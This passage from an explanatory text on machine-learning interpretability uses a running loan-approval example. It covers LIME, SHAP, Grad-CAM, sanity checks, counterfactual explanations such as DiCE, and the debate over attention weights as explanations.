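LIME starts from the applicant instead of a baseline. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. For text, the altered copies lack some of the words. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out. Copies that are more like the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues give a copy $z$ of the original $x$ the weight

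$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between them and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight declines. LIME then looks for the linear formula $g$ that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the model. To keep the explanation short, the user sets a maximum number of features, and LIME selects that many before it fits the final weights. With a limit of two, it would probably leave job tenure out of the loan explanation.

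The loan example has only eight possible copies, so LIME could use all of them and only the weights would need to be chosen. The table shows three ways to weight them. In the middle row, the squared distance is the number of problems removed and $\sigma$ is 1, so a copy with one problem removed has a weight of 0.37 and the baseline applicant, with all three removed, has a weight of 0.05.

| Weighting | D | M | T | Fitted score, applicant (true: 25) | Fitted score, baseline (true: 70) |
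|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases equally | −15 | −25 | −5 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| Kernel width of 1 | −17.3 | −27.3 | −5 | 25.7 | 75.3 |
| Only the applicant and the three cases with one problem removed | −20 | −30 | −5 | 25 | 80 |

With equal weights, half of the cases include missed payments, so the estimated effect of high debt is the average of 10 and 20 points, or 15. As the weighting narrows, nearly all the weight falls on cases with missed payments, where high debt takes off 20 points. The narrow estimate is more useful to an officer who wants to know how much this applicant would gain by paying off the debt, though the wide one better describes how the model treats debt in general. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb, and nothing in the method identifies the correct width.

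The equal-weight scores match SHAP's only because no more than two problems interact in this model. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting, called Kernel SHAP, that makes a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values for any model. With three features, it forces the formula to give exactly 70 for the baseline and 25 for the applicant, and it weights the six cases in between equally. Unlike LIME, it doesn't give cases more weight the closer they are to the applicant.

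Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can fail in two ways. Its building blocks may be unsuitable. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches can't show that the colour was responsible. Or the model may be so irregular, even close to the case, that no linear formula fits. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing this to the user. This is worth doing, but a good fit shows only that the formula matches the cases that carry weight. The equal-weight formula is wrong by 2.5 points for each of the eight cases. The narrow formula has four adjustable numbers, so it fits its four cases perfectly, but it is wrong by 10 points for the baseline applicant.

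### Grad-CAM: weighting a network's internal maps

SHAP and LIME need only a model's outputs, while Grad-CAM works with the inside of a convolutional network. Such a network turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps a texture of fur, appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM first calculates a gradient for every cell of every map, meaning how much the score for the chosen label would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each map, so that each map gets a single weight:

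$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$, $y^c$ is the score for label $c$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps with all negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

Take a network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. If the gradients for the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, its weight is 0.5. Let the weight of the second be −0.2. Then

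$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.6\\-0.2&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right cell contained fairly strong evidence against the label, but in the heatmap it looks the same as a cell with no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other objects. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. Removing them makes sense for separating a dog from a cat, but a radiologist might well want to see what counted against a diagnosis.

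Averaging the gradients also loses information. If the gradients are +0.4 in half of a map's cells and −0.4 in the other half, the map gets a weight of zero and disappears from the explanation, even though the network's score depends on it.

A Grad-CAM heatmap has the same resolution as the feature maps it is computed from. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 14 by 14 grid gives cells 16 pixels wide, and a hairline fracture could easily fit inside one. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths it, which makes the contours look more precise than they are.

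Earlier layers often have finer grids, but they respond to simpler patterns such as edges. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer as a compromise. When they moved to shallower layers in the ResNet network, the maps became much worse at distinguishing between labels. A developer who tries several layers and keeps the best-looking map is selecting for plausibility, so fixing the layer in advance is safer.

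Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest bright region. With one guess per image, the error rate was 56.5%, counting images the network mislabelled as errors, compared with 61.1% for maps based on plain gradients. This test measures whether the map covers the object, not whether the network used the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test.

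Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, which computes gradients for individual pixels and discards negative values along the way. The result shows the cat's stripes as well as its position. It looks more informative than the plain heatmap, but it did badly in a later test.

### Repeat runs

SHAP and LIME usually work from random samples, because 20 yes/no features have more than a million combinations. Two runs on the same applicant can therefore give different scores. If software randomly sampled the orders in the loan example, high debt would count for 10 points in about half of them and 20 in the rest. An average over four orders would typically be off by about 2.5 points, and one over 100 by about half a point. With four orders, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them would put missed payments before high debt, and the chart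 would then show the two as equally important.

Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get little weight. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which LIME and SHAP explanations were unstable. A developer can explain the same case ten times and see whether the top features or their signs change. If they do, a larger sample will usually help.

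Grad-CAM uses no random sampling, so repeating it on the same image and network gives the same map. This stability does not show that the map is faithful to the network. A program that gave high debt as the reason for every loan refusal would also be stable, even when debt played no part in the decision.

### Randomising the model's weights

If a developer replaces a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random numbers, the network loses everything it learned, and an explanation of what it learned should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised networks for recognising photographs, handwritten digits and clothing, one layer at a time from the output end, and compared each new saliency map with the original.

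Randomizing the network's layers changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues observed that the maps from these two methods resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Much of the convincing detail in Guided Grad-CAM therefore seems to come from the photograph rather than from what the network learned.

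In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Grad-CAM's maps became more broken up, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They argue that if an explanation stays the same when someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

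Looking at the maps is not enough. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed a recognisable bird after several layers had been randomised, even though the signs of its scores no longer bore any relation to the original. Whether a method passes can also depend on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but on a measure of visual structure, its maps of photographs stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs on a coarse grid, which look much alike.

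*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight the right object. Guided backpropagation passed on these images. This weakens the case for banning a method everywhere because it failed on one set of photographs, and suggests running the test on the images that the decision aid will handle.

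Researchers still use the original test, which randomizes a model's weights to see whether the maps change. Failing it is good evidence against a map, but passing shows only that the map depends on the model somehow. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it applies the test to a new image model and takes the large changes in the maps as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. SHAP and LIME are unlikely to fail the test because they get all their information from the model's outputs, which random weights would change.

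### Deleting the top-ranked features

Another check is to remove the features ranked most important and see whether the output changes more than it does after removing the same number at random. For the loan applicant, removing missed payments raises the applicant's score from 25 to 55. Removing high debt instead raises it to 45, and removing short job tenure raises it to 30. All the SHAP and LIME rankings computed from the clean baseline or the applicant's neighbours pass this check.

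With images and text, it is again hard to decide what should replace the missing feature. A photograph with grey patches looks unlike the training data, so the model's output may change because the picture is strange rather than because the covered area was important. The choice of replacement can also favour one method, since an explanation produced by greying out patches will probably do well on a test that does the same.

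Krishna and colleagues describe Remove and Retrain, which avoids the first problem by deleting the top-ranked features from the data and training the model again. They object that many people who need explanations have no access to the model. The result is also hard to interpret, because the retrained model is a different model. In the postcode example, a new model without payment histories could use the postcode instead and lose no accuracy. The test would then count against an explanation that had correctly named missed payments.

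*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reviews research on such tests and reports that the faithfulness of importance scores depends on both the task and the model. A bank therefore can't rely on another bank's tests of SHAP and should repeat its own after replacing its model.

### When two methods disagree

Developers often run two methods on the same case and feel reassured if they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. They did not count differences in the scores alone, since 24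 of the 25 thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. The strictest, signed rank agreement, counts a feature only if both explanations also give it the same rank and sign. By all six measures, the wide and narrow LIME explanations of the loan applicant agree perfectly, even though their scores for high debt and missed payments differ by 5 points. Changing SHAP's baseline to the applicant with missed payments produces a disagreement, because high debt then comes first.

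They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, though not Grad-CAM, on tables, text and images. For a neural network that used seven features to rate defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features. It was severe on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words at the same rank. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they used the same patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two of the gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

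About 25 researchers and practitioners also looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. People chose Kernel SHAP two thirds of the time when it disagreed with the other explanation.

Two methods can disagree and both be right. SHAP measures a difference from a baseline and a plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so they can give the same feature opposite signs. When methods disagree about a case, it helps to work out which comparison the officer needs. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that they are correct, because they may share mistakes. This is likely with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both replace features with neutral values and fit a linear formula.

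*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. The developer can choose how much weight to give to agreement. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement trained into a model is no longer independent evidence about the explanations.

### What attribution scores cannot show

Even a carefully run calculation has limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) examines methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. A linear method explains the sum of two models by adding their separate explanations. The paper proves that, for any reasonably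 flexible class of models, including neural networks, someone who uses such scores to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. A model scores applicants on income alone, giving 40 points at the baseline income of £20,000 and 50 points to an applicant who earns £30,000. Completeness requires that income receive +10. Many models fit this description. In one, the score rises steadily with income, so a pay rise would help the applicant. In another, the score climbs to 60 at £25,000 and then falls, so a pay rise would hurt. Income gets +10 in both cases, so nobody could tell from that number which model the bank is using.

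The +10 still correctly describes the difference from the baseline. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that people can infer from it what would happen if the income changed, which is the inference an applicant looking for advice would naturally make. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that the conditional version of SHAP can give credit to features that the model ignores, as in the postcode example.

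The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP may work well on a particular model. It also does not apply to simple models. If a model adds up independent features with fixed weights $w_j$, SHAP gives feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$, the weight times the applicant's distance from the average. Anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight and predict the effect of any change. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they still predict the effect of very small changes well. It does not cover LIME either, but LIME's result depends on the kernel width.

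*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers this result unsurprising, because nobody should expect one number per feature to capture a very irregular model. It claims a more troubling result of its own, that such scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the loan applicant, this would mean reporting −40 for high debt and missed payments together and −5 for job tenure. The two scores still add up to −45, and the method needs no rule for splitting the extra 10 points lost when both problems occur together.

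Defenders of these methods accept many of the criticisms. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* agrees that nobody has defined a perfect attribution and that correlated features cause problems, but treats these mainly as guidance for research. It calls refusing to use any method until a flawless one exists "explainability perfectionism". Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence, which cites SHAP's contribution to discoveries in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour.

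The defence is stronger for scientists than for loan officers. A scientist can test what a score suggests on new data, and will lose some time if the score was misleading. A loan officer acts on the explanation straight away and may never learn that it was misleading.

The officer often doesn't need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the question is specific, running the model several times on altered inputs can answer it better than many attribution methods that are more complicated. To learn whether paying off the debt would help this applicant, the officer can remove the debt from the application and run the model again. The score rises to 45, which is still a refusal.

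## How counterfactual explanations are found and what they add to importance scores

Clearing the debt would still leave the loan applicant 5 points short of approval. The officer could go on trying other changes by hand, and a counterfactual method automates this search. Among all the altered applications that the model would approve, it looks for the one closest to the original. There are only seven ways to remove one or more of the applicant's three problems, so a program can try them all. These four matter most:

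| Problems removed | Points credited by SHAP | Actual gain | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (missed payments) | 25 | 30 | 55 | Approve |
| D (high debt) | 15 | 20 | 45 | Refuse |
| T (short time in job) | 5 | 5 | 30 | Refuse |
| D and T | 20 | 25 | 50 | Approve |

The other three combinations also lead to approval, but they include changes that the applicant doesn't need. So there are two counterfactual explanations. The model would have recommended approval if the applicant had never missed a payment, or if the applicant had both low debt and more time in the job.

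High debt has the second-largest Shapley value, but lowering it wouldn't change the decision alone. If the past missed payments stay on record, the applicant can be approved only with both lower debt and a longer time in the job, even though short job tenure has the smallest Shapley value. The Shapley values are also a poor guide to whether these two changes are enough. The applicant needs 25 more points, and someone who read the values as points to be gained would expect the changes to add 20. They actually add 25, because the Shapley value for debt is an average that includes cases without missed payments, where debt takes off fewer points.

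### Defining the closest alternative

A real application may have dozens of features with many possible values, so a program can't try every combination. It needs a measure of distance and an efficient way to search. If $x$ is the original application, $x'$ an altered one, $h$ the model's decision and $d$ the distance, the task is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x).$$

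Wachter and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty, which lets them use the same software that trains neural networks:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $f$ is the model's numerical output and $y'$ is the output the person wants. When $\lambda$ is small, the search stays near the original application and may miss the target. The program raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Because the search can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

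Features come in different units, so the distance has to put pounds and years on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results. If this deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, raising income by £5,000 adds 0.5 to the distance and paying off £3,000 of debt adds 1.5. If either change alone would lead to approval, the search would return the higher income. The deviation measures how much people usually differ, which may have little to do with how hard the change is for a particular applicant.

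A test on law students by Wachter and colleagues shows how much the choice of distance measure affects the result. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and the search looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned a value of −1 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, though the usual scale ends at about 4. With the median-based distance, it kept the grade-point average the same and raised the exam score to 34.9.

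### Few changes, possible changes and several options

The closest alternative may require a change the applicant cannot make, or it may change twelve features slightly, which makes it hard to read. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) therefore lists sparsity, meaning that only a few features change, as an aim separate from keeping the total distance small. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences already encourages sparsity, because spreading a change over many features does not reduce the total.

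Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that looks for several alternatives at once. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i,x) - \lambda_2 \det(K),$$

where $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are the alternatives and $y$ is the wanted decision. The first term penalises alternatives that don't change the decision, the next penalises distance from the original, and the last rewards variety. Each entry of the matrix $K$ is $1/(1+d(c_i,c_j))$, so its determinant is zero when two alternatives are identical and rises as they move apart.

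Suppose the officer wants two alternatives for the loan applicant, and each removed problem counts as a distance of 1. One possible pair is "remove M" and "remove M and T", and another is "remove M" and "remove D and T". All of these alternatives lead to approval, and both pairs have an average distance of 1.5. The alternatives in the first pair differ on only one problem, which gives a determinant of $1-(1/2)^2 = 0.75$. Those in the second pair differ on all three, which gives $1-(1/4)^2 \approx 0.94$, so DiCE would choose the second pair. That pair is also better for the applicant because it includes a way to get approved without removing the missed payments.

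The earlier method's squared penalty keeps pulling the output towards the target even after the decision has changed, which can lead to larger changes than the person needs. DiCE stops penalising the output once it is safely past the threshold. Users can also limit a feature to a range or name the features that may change. Mothilal and colleagues deal with sparsity after the search, by adjusting the alternatives it found.

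DiCE measures distance between categories crudely. Any change of category counts as 1, so getting a university degree counts the same as any other category change, although Mothilal and colleagues note how hard a degree is to obtain. The search is also not guaranteed to find a counterfactual, and it needs a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have gradients.

One test of counterfactual explanations used a very simple program in place of people. Trained on a handful of counterfactuals, the program predicted the model's decisions on similar cases about as well as LIME did. This is evidence that counterfactuals contain information about how the model behaves near the original case, but a person may not generalise from examples as consistently as a program does.

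### Which features drive the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance scores are unsuitable for explaining a decision. A bank computes a score and then compares it with a threshold, and SHAP normally explains only the score. If the bank in the loan example lowered its threshold from 50 to 45, paying off the debt would be enough for approval, but every SHAP score would stay the same.

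Under one definition, a counterfactual explanation is a set of features that is causal and irreducible. The set is causal if changing all of its features changes the decision, and irreducible if changing only some of them never does. The sets {M} and {D, T} satisfy both conditions. "Causal" here refers only to effects within the computer system.

One of their examples has three yes/no features, all of them "yes". The feature with the largest Shapley value, 10 compared with 6 for each of the others, never affects the decision. It raises the score only when another feature has already taken the score past the threshold.

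Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that SHAP scores are not enough to identify which changes would reverse a decision, even when SHAP is applied to the decision itself, counting 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. Suppose either of two problems is sufficient for refusal, and an applicant has both. The applicant must fix both, and each gets a score of 0.5. If the bank instead refuses only people with both problems, fixing either one is enough, but each still gets 0.5. A feature that could reverse the decision alone can also get a score of zero because opposite effects cancel out, as in the example from Létoffé and colleagues.

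These situations also occur with real data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, and simulated a bank that refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount the most important feature in all four refusals they examined. One of these applicants had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, but only one explanation applied to both. In a charity mailing system that combined two models, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP score in the model that predicted the donation, but it appeared in every counterfactual explanation of the system's decision to write to a particular household.

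*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary if changing it alone changes the decision, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the decision however the other features change. For the loan applicant, missed payments are necessary for refusal but not sufficient, since an applicant whose only problem is missed payments is approved. High debt is neither necessary nor sufficient for refusal.

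On two of their three datasets, they found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three of LIME or SHAP than by changing the top three, probably partly because there are more features outside the top three than in it. A more worrying result came from their hospital example, in which a model with over 200 features predicted which patients the hospital would admit. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced more counterfactuals than changing its first-ranked one. The three methods also disagreed about which features were most important. DiCE ranked measurements from triage highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and SHAP ranked demographic details highest.

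### What a counterfactual leaves out

Importance scores show how strongly each feature counted and in which direction, which a single counterfactual omits. "The model would have recommended approval without the missed payments" doesn't show that high debt also lowered this applicant's total by 20 points, or what counted in the applicant's favour. An officer who saw only this explanation might think the application was otherwise excellent.

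Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) point out in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* that a counterfactual with several changes presents them as equally important. They propose scoring each change. One of their methods repeatedly makes whichever remaining change raises the output most. The other, CounterShapley, averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be made, as SHAP does, but compares the original case with its counterfactual instead of with an average case. In their example, a credit card applicant would be approved if they were 28 instead of 20 and earned $4,000 instead of $1,200. CounterShapley attributes 53.3% of the improvement to salary and 46.7% to age.

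For the loan applicant's route through debt and job tenure, both methods attribute 20 of the 25 points to debt and 5 to job tenure. The applicant can see from this that most of the improvement comes from paying off the debt. The applicant still needs the list of changes, because a bar chart showing 80% and 20% could suggest that job tenure is optional, when the model would still recommend refusal without those last 5 points.

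### Too many answers, and impossible ones

A decision often has several explanations that are about equally close, and someone has to choose among them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest giving each change a penalty. If a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, telling him that a woman would not have received the warning is true but useless. An infinite penalty for changing sex would direct the search to daily habits instead. In a simulated advertising system based on Facebook Likes, they gave obscure pages a higher penalty, and the explanations then used better-known pages, though sometimes more of them. Whoever sets the penalties also decides which reasons people hear, so a bank could steer explanations away from features it would rather not discuss.

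Choosing among counterfactual explanations can also hide discrimination. Wachter and colleagues found that the counterfactuals for black law students included a change of race, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. But they warn that a counterfactual without a change of race doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because changing race might also have altered the prediction.

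Most methods change each feature as if it were independent of the rest, which can lead to impossible advice. Mothilal and colleagues, who introduced DiCE, described a counterfactual in which someone gains a higher degree and becomes younger, and they proposed filtering out such cases with causal rules. Other conflicts are less obvious. The loan applicant might take a better-paid job to clear the debt, but this would restart their time in the job and block the only available route. Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and because a person checking a file for errors doesn't need one. A debt can be recorded wrongly whatever the applicant's income.

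*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods like DiCE rely only on the trained model. People may still read real-world causes into the explanations. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether this happens in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They asked 93 people what a friend called Tom should do to raise his salary. Some also learned that an AI had predicted a salary below £30,000, and some of these were also shown counterfactuals, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

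People who saw the counterfactuals were more inclined to treat the features as real causes of a higher salary. In a further experiment, telling participants that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. The explanations were invented and always implied that the feature helped, so some participants may have taken them as hints about the expected answer. Even so, such a warning is very easy to add to a loan letter.

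### Answers that expire

Advice about the future holds only while the model stays the same, as Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge. The loan applicant who pays off the debt and stays in the job would score exactly 50. If the bank retrained its model in the meantime and the new model deducted 21 points for missed payments instead of 20, the applicant would score 49 and be refused again after years of effort. Searching for the smallest change generally carries this risk because the search tends to stop just past the threshold, so a slightly larger change would be safer.

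*DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds robustness requirements to DiCE's search. In its experiments, models performed noticeably worse on counterfactuals from standard DiCE than on the original data, which suggests that some of those counterfactuals did not match the models' decision boundaries. The extended method gave more stable results, though its search took longer for some models. These experiments used models trained on the original data, but an applicant needs to know whether advice given today will still work on the model the bank uses in two years.

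### Altered pictures

Useful counterfactuals are harder to find for images, because the smallest change that alters a label is often invisible. Researchers who study adversarial examples deliberately make such changes to fool image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues note that searching for an adversarial example is essentially the same as searching for a counterfactual, but it tends to change many pixels very slightly and produce an image just outside the range of real ones. A radiologist who compared such an image with the original X-ray would learn nothing about the diagnosis.

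The altered image therefore has to look like a real one. A generative model trained to produce realistic pictures can, for example, draw the same chest with a smaller heart. The explanation depends on this model as well as the one making the diagnosis. If the generative model also brightens the lungs when it shrinks the heart, the radiologist can't tell which change affected the diagnosis, and may be convinced by a realistic picture that it was the wrong one.

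Another approach avoids working with single pixels. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, which converts images and text into something like a table of features. It first finds any change that alters the label, then refines that change. One program can therefore handle tables, text and images, but changing a feature may still leave an image looking unnatural.

### The applicant and the official

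Counterfactual research has mostly concerned the person affected by a decision, but an official who must judge whether the model's advice is right needs different counterfactuals. The applicant can't change past missed payments, so an explanation useful to them concerns debt and job tenure. The missed payments are a better starting point for the officer, because if that entry is wrong, correcting it reverses the recommendation, while correcting an error in the debt entry alone would not. The officer can also ask whether there was a good reason for the missed payments, such as a hospital stay, that the model couldn't take into account. But if the entry is correct and there was no such reason, the counterfactual doesn't show whether this person will repay.

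The comparison values may also need to differ by audience. Fernández-Loría and colleagues first replaced features with the average for all borrowers, which put one refused applicant's income $9,065 too low. The gap grew to $32,568 when they instead used the value expected of similar applicants whom the bank would approve. The average may be enough for a manager who wants to know why the system refused the loan, but an applicant who wants to know what to aim for needs the comparison with similar applicants.

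Officials also need to examine advice to approve. Fernández-Loría and colleagues concentrate on decisions that depart from a system's default, because the explanation for a default decision is often just that there was too little evidence against it. Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well. That seems right for a loan officer, because a mistaken approval can cost the bank the whole loan. An applicant with high debt and a short time in the job scores 55 and is approved, but would be refused with missed payments on file, so the officer knows to check that the payment record is complete.

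The best evidence on how to present counterfactuals comes from people in the role of applicant. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked 252 laypeople to imagine that an algorithm had refused their loan applications. Half of the explanations gave an exact target for each feature, such as an income of $854. The others gave a range, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, with approval guaranteed for any application within all the ranges. Each participant saw only one type, shown as a table, sentences or marks on number lines.

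Participants then answered 12 questions about which change would lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature was closest to causing a refusal. Those shown ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those shown exact targets. The group shown ranges also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.33 out of 25 compared with 13.49. Understanding did not clearly differ between tables, sentences and number lines, but people took about 6 minutes with number lines and 8 with sentences.

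The comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people given exact targets, 45 judged applications by how close they seemed to the target, although a nearby application can still fail. Of the 127 given ranges, 59 checked whether the values fell inside them. Ranges also contain more information, and seeing where a range ends makes it much easier to tell which feature is closest to causing a refusal. So the experiment is good evidence for giving applicants ranges, but it doesn't show that people understand the same information better in that form.

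Sixty-nine participants wondered why the algorithm required a particular change, especially when the change seemed illogical, such as requesting a larger loan. The explanation showed only what the algorithm would accept, not why. Participants shown ranges also trusted the algorithm more, although its decisions were the same for everyone. VanNostrand and colleagues had no group without explanations and did not ask anyone to judge whether a refusal was correct, so their results can't show whether ranges would help a loan officer.

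Several alternatives can also be hard to take in at once. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) starts from a table of five DiCE counterfactuals for one person and uses a language model to explain the set in words, on the grounds that the options help only if people understand them. The language model may add reasons that don't come from the counterfactuals, such as a plausible story about why a larger loan is safer. Someone can check each proposed change by running it through the original model, but that would not test the added reasons.

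## Why attention maps are contested as explanations

A language model that describes counterfactuals can add reasons that the original model never used. Attention maps instead display weights from the model's own computation, but these weights may not show which words mattered to the result.

### How attention works

A neural network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. From each vector, an attention layer computes three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position in the text, the layer compares that position's query with the key of every word, and a closer match gives the word a higher score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each word's value vector by its weight and adds up the results:

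$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\bigl(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\bigr)}{\sum_m \exp\bigl(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\bigr)}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of the position being updated, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of word $j$, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight.

Suppose a model judging the review "a dull film" gives the three words scores of 0, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Suppose also that each word's value is a single number, negative for a bad review, and that the three values are 0, −3 and 0.5. The weighted sum is then about −1.9, and nearly all of it comes from "dull", the word with the largest weight.

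People understandably read these weights as importance, since there is one for each word, they add up to 100%, and the model has to compute them anyway. That reading is correct in this example because each value contains information about only one word, and the word with the largest weight also has the largest value. Neither condition generally holds in real models.

### Jain and Wallace's experiments

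If attention weights show which words were responsible for an output, they should rank the words in much the same order as other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge notes, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, so the vector at each position also contains information from the surrounding words. A single attention layer then combined these vectors.

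They compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and the class. For film reviews, agreement with gradients was 0.37, which means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

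Agreement was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower with the LSTM because it mixes information across words. The map may show a large weight over the word "waste", but that weight applies to a vector that already contains information from the rest of the sentence.

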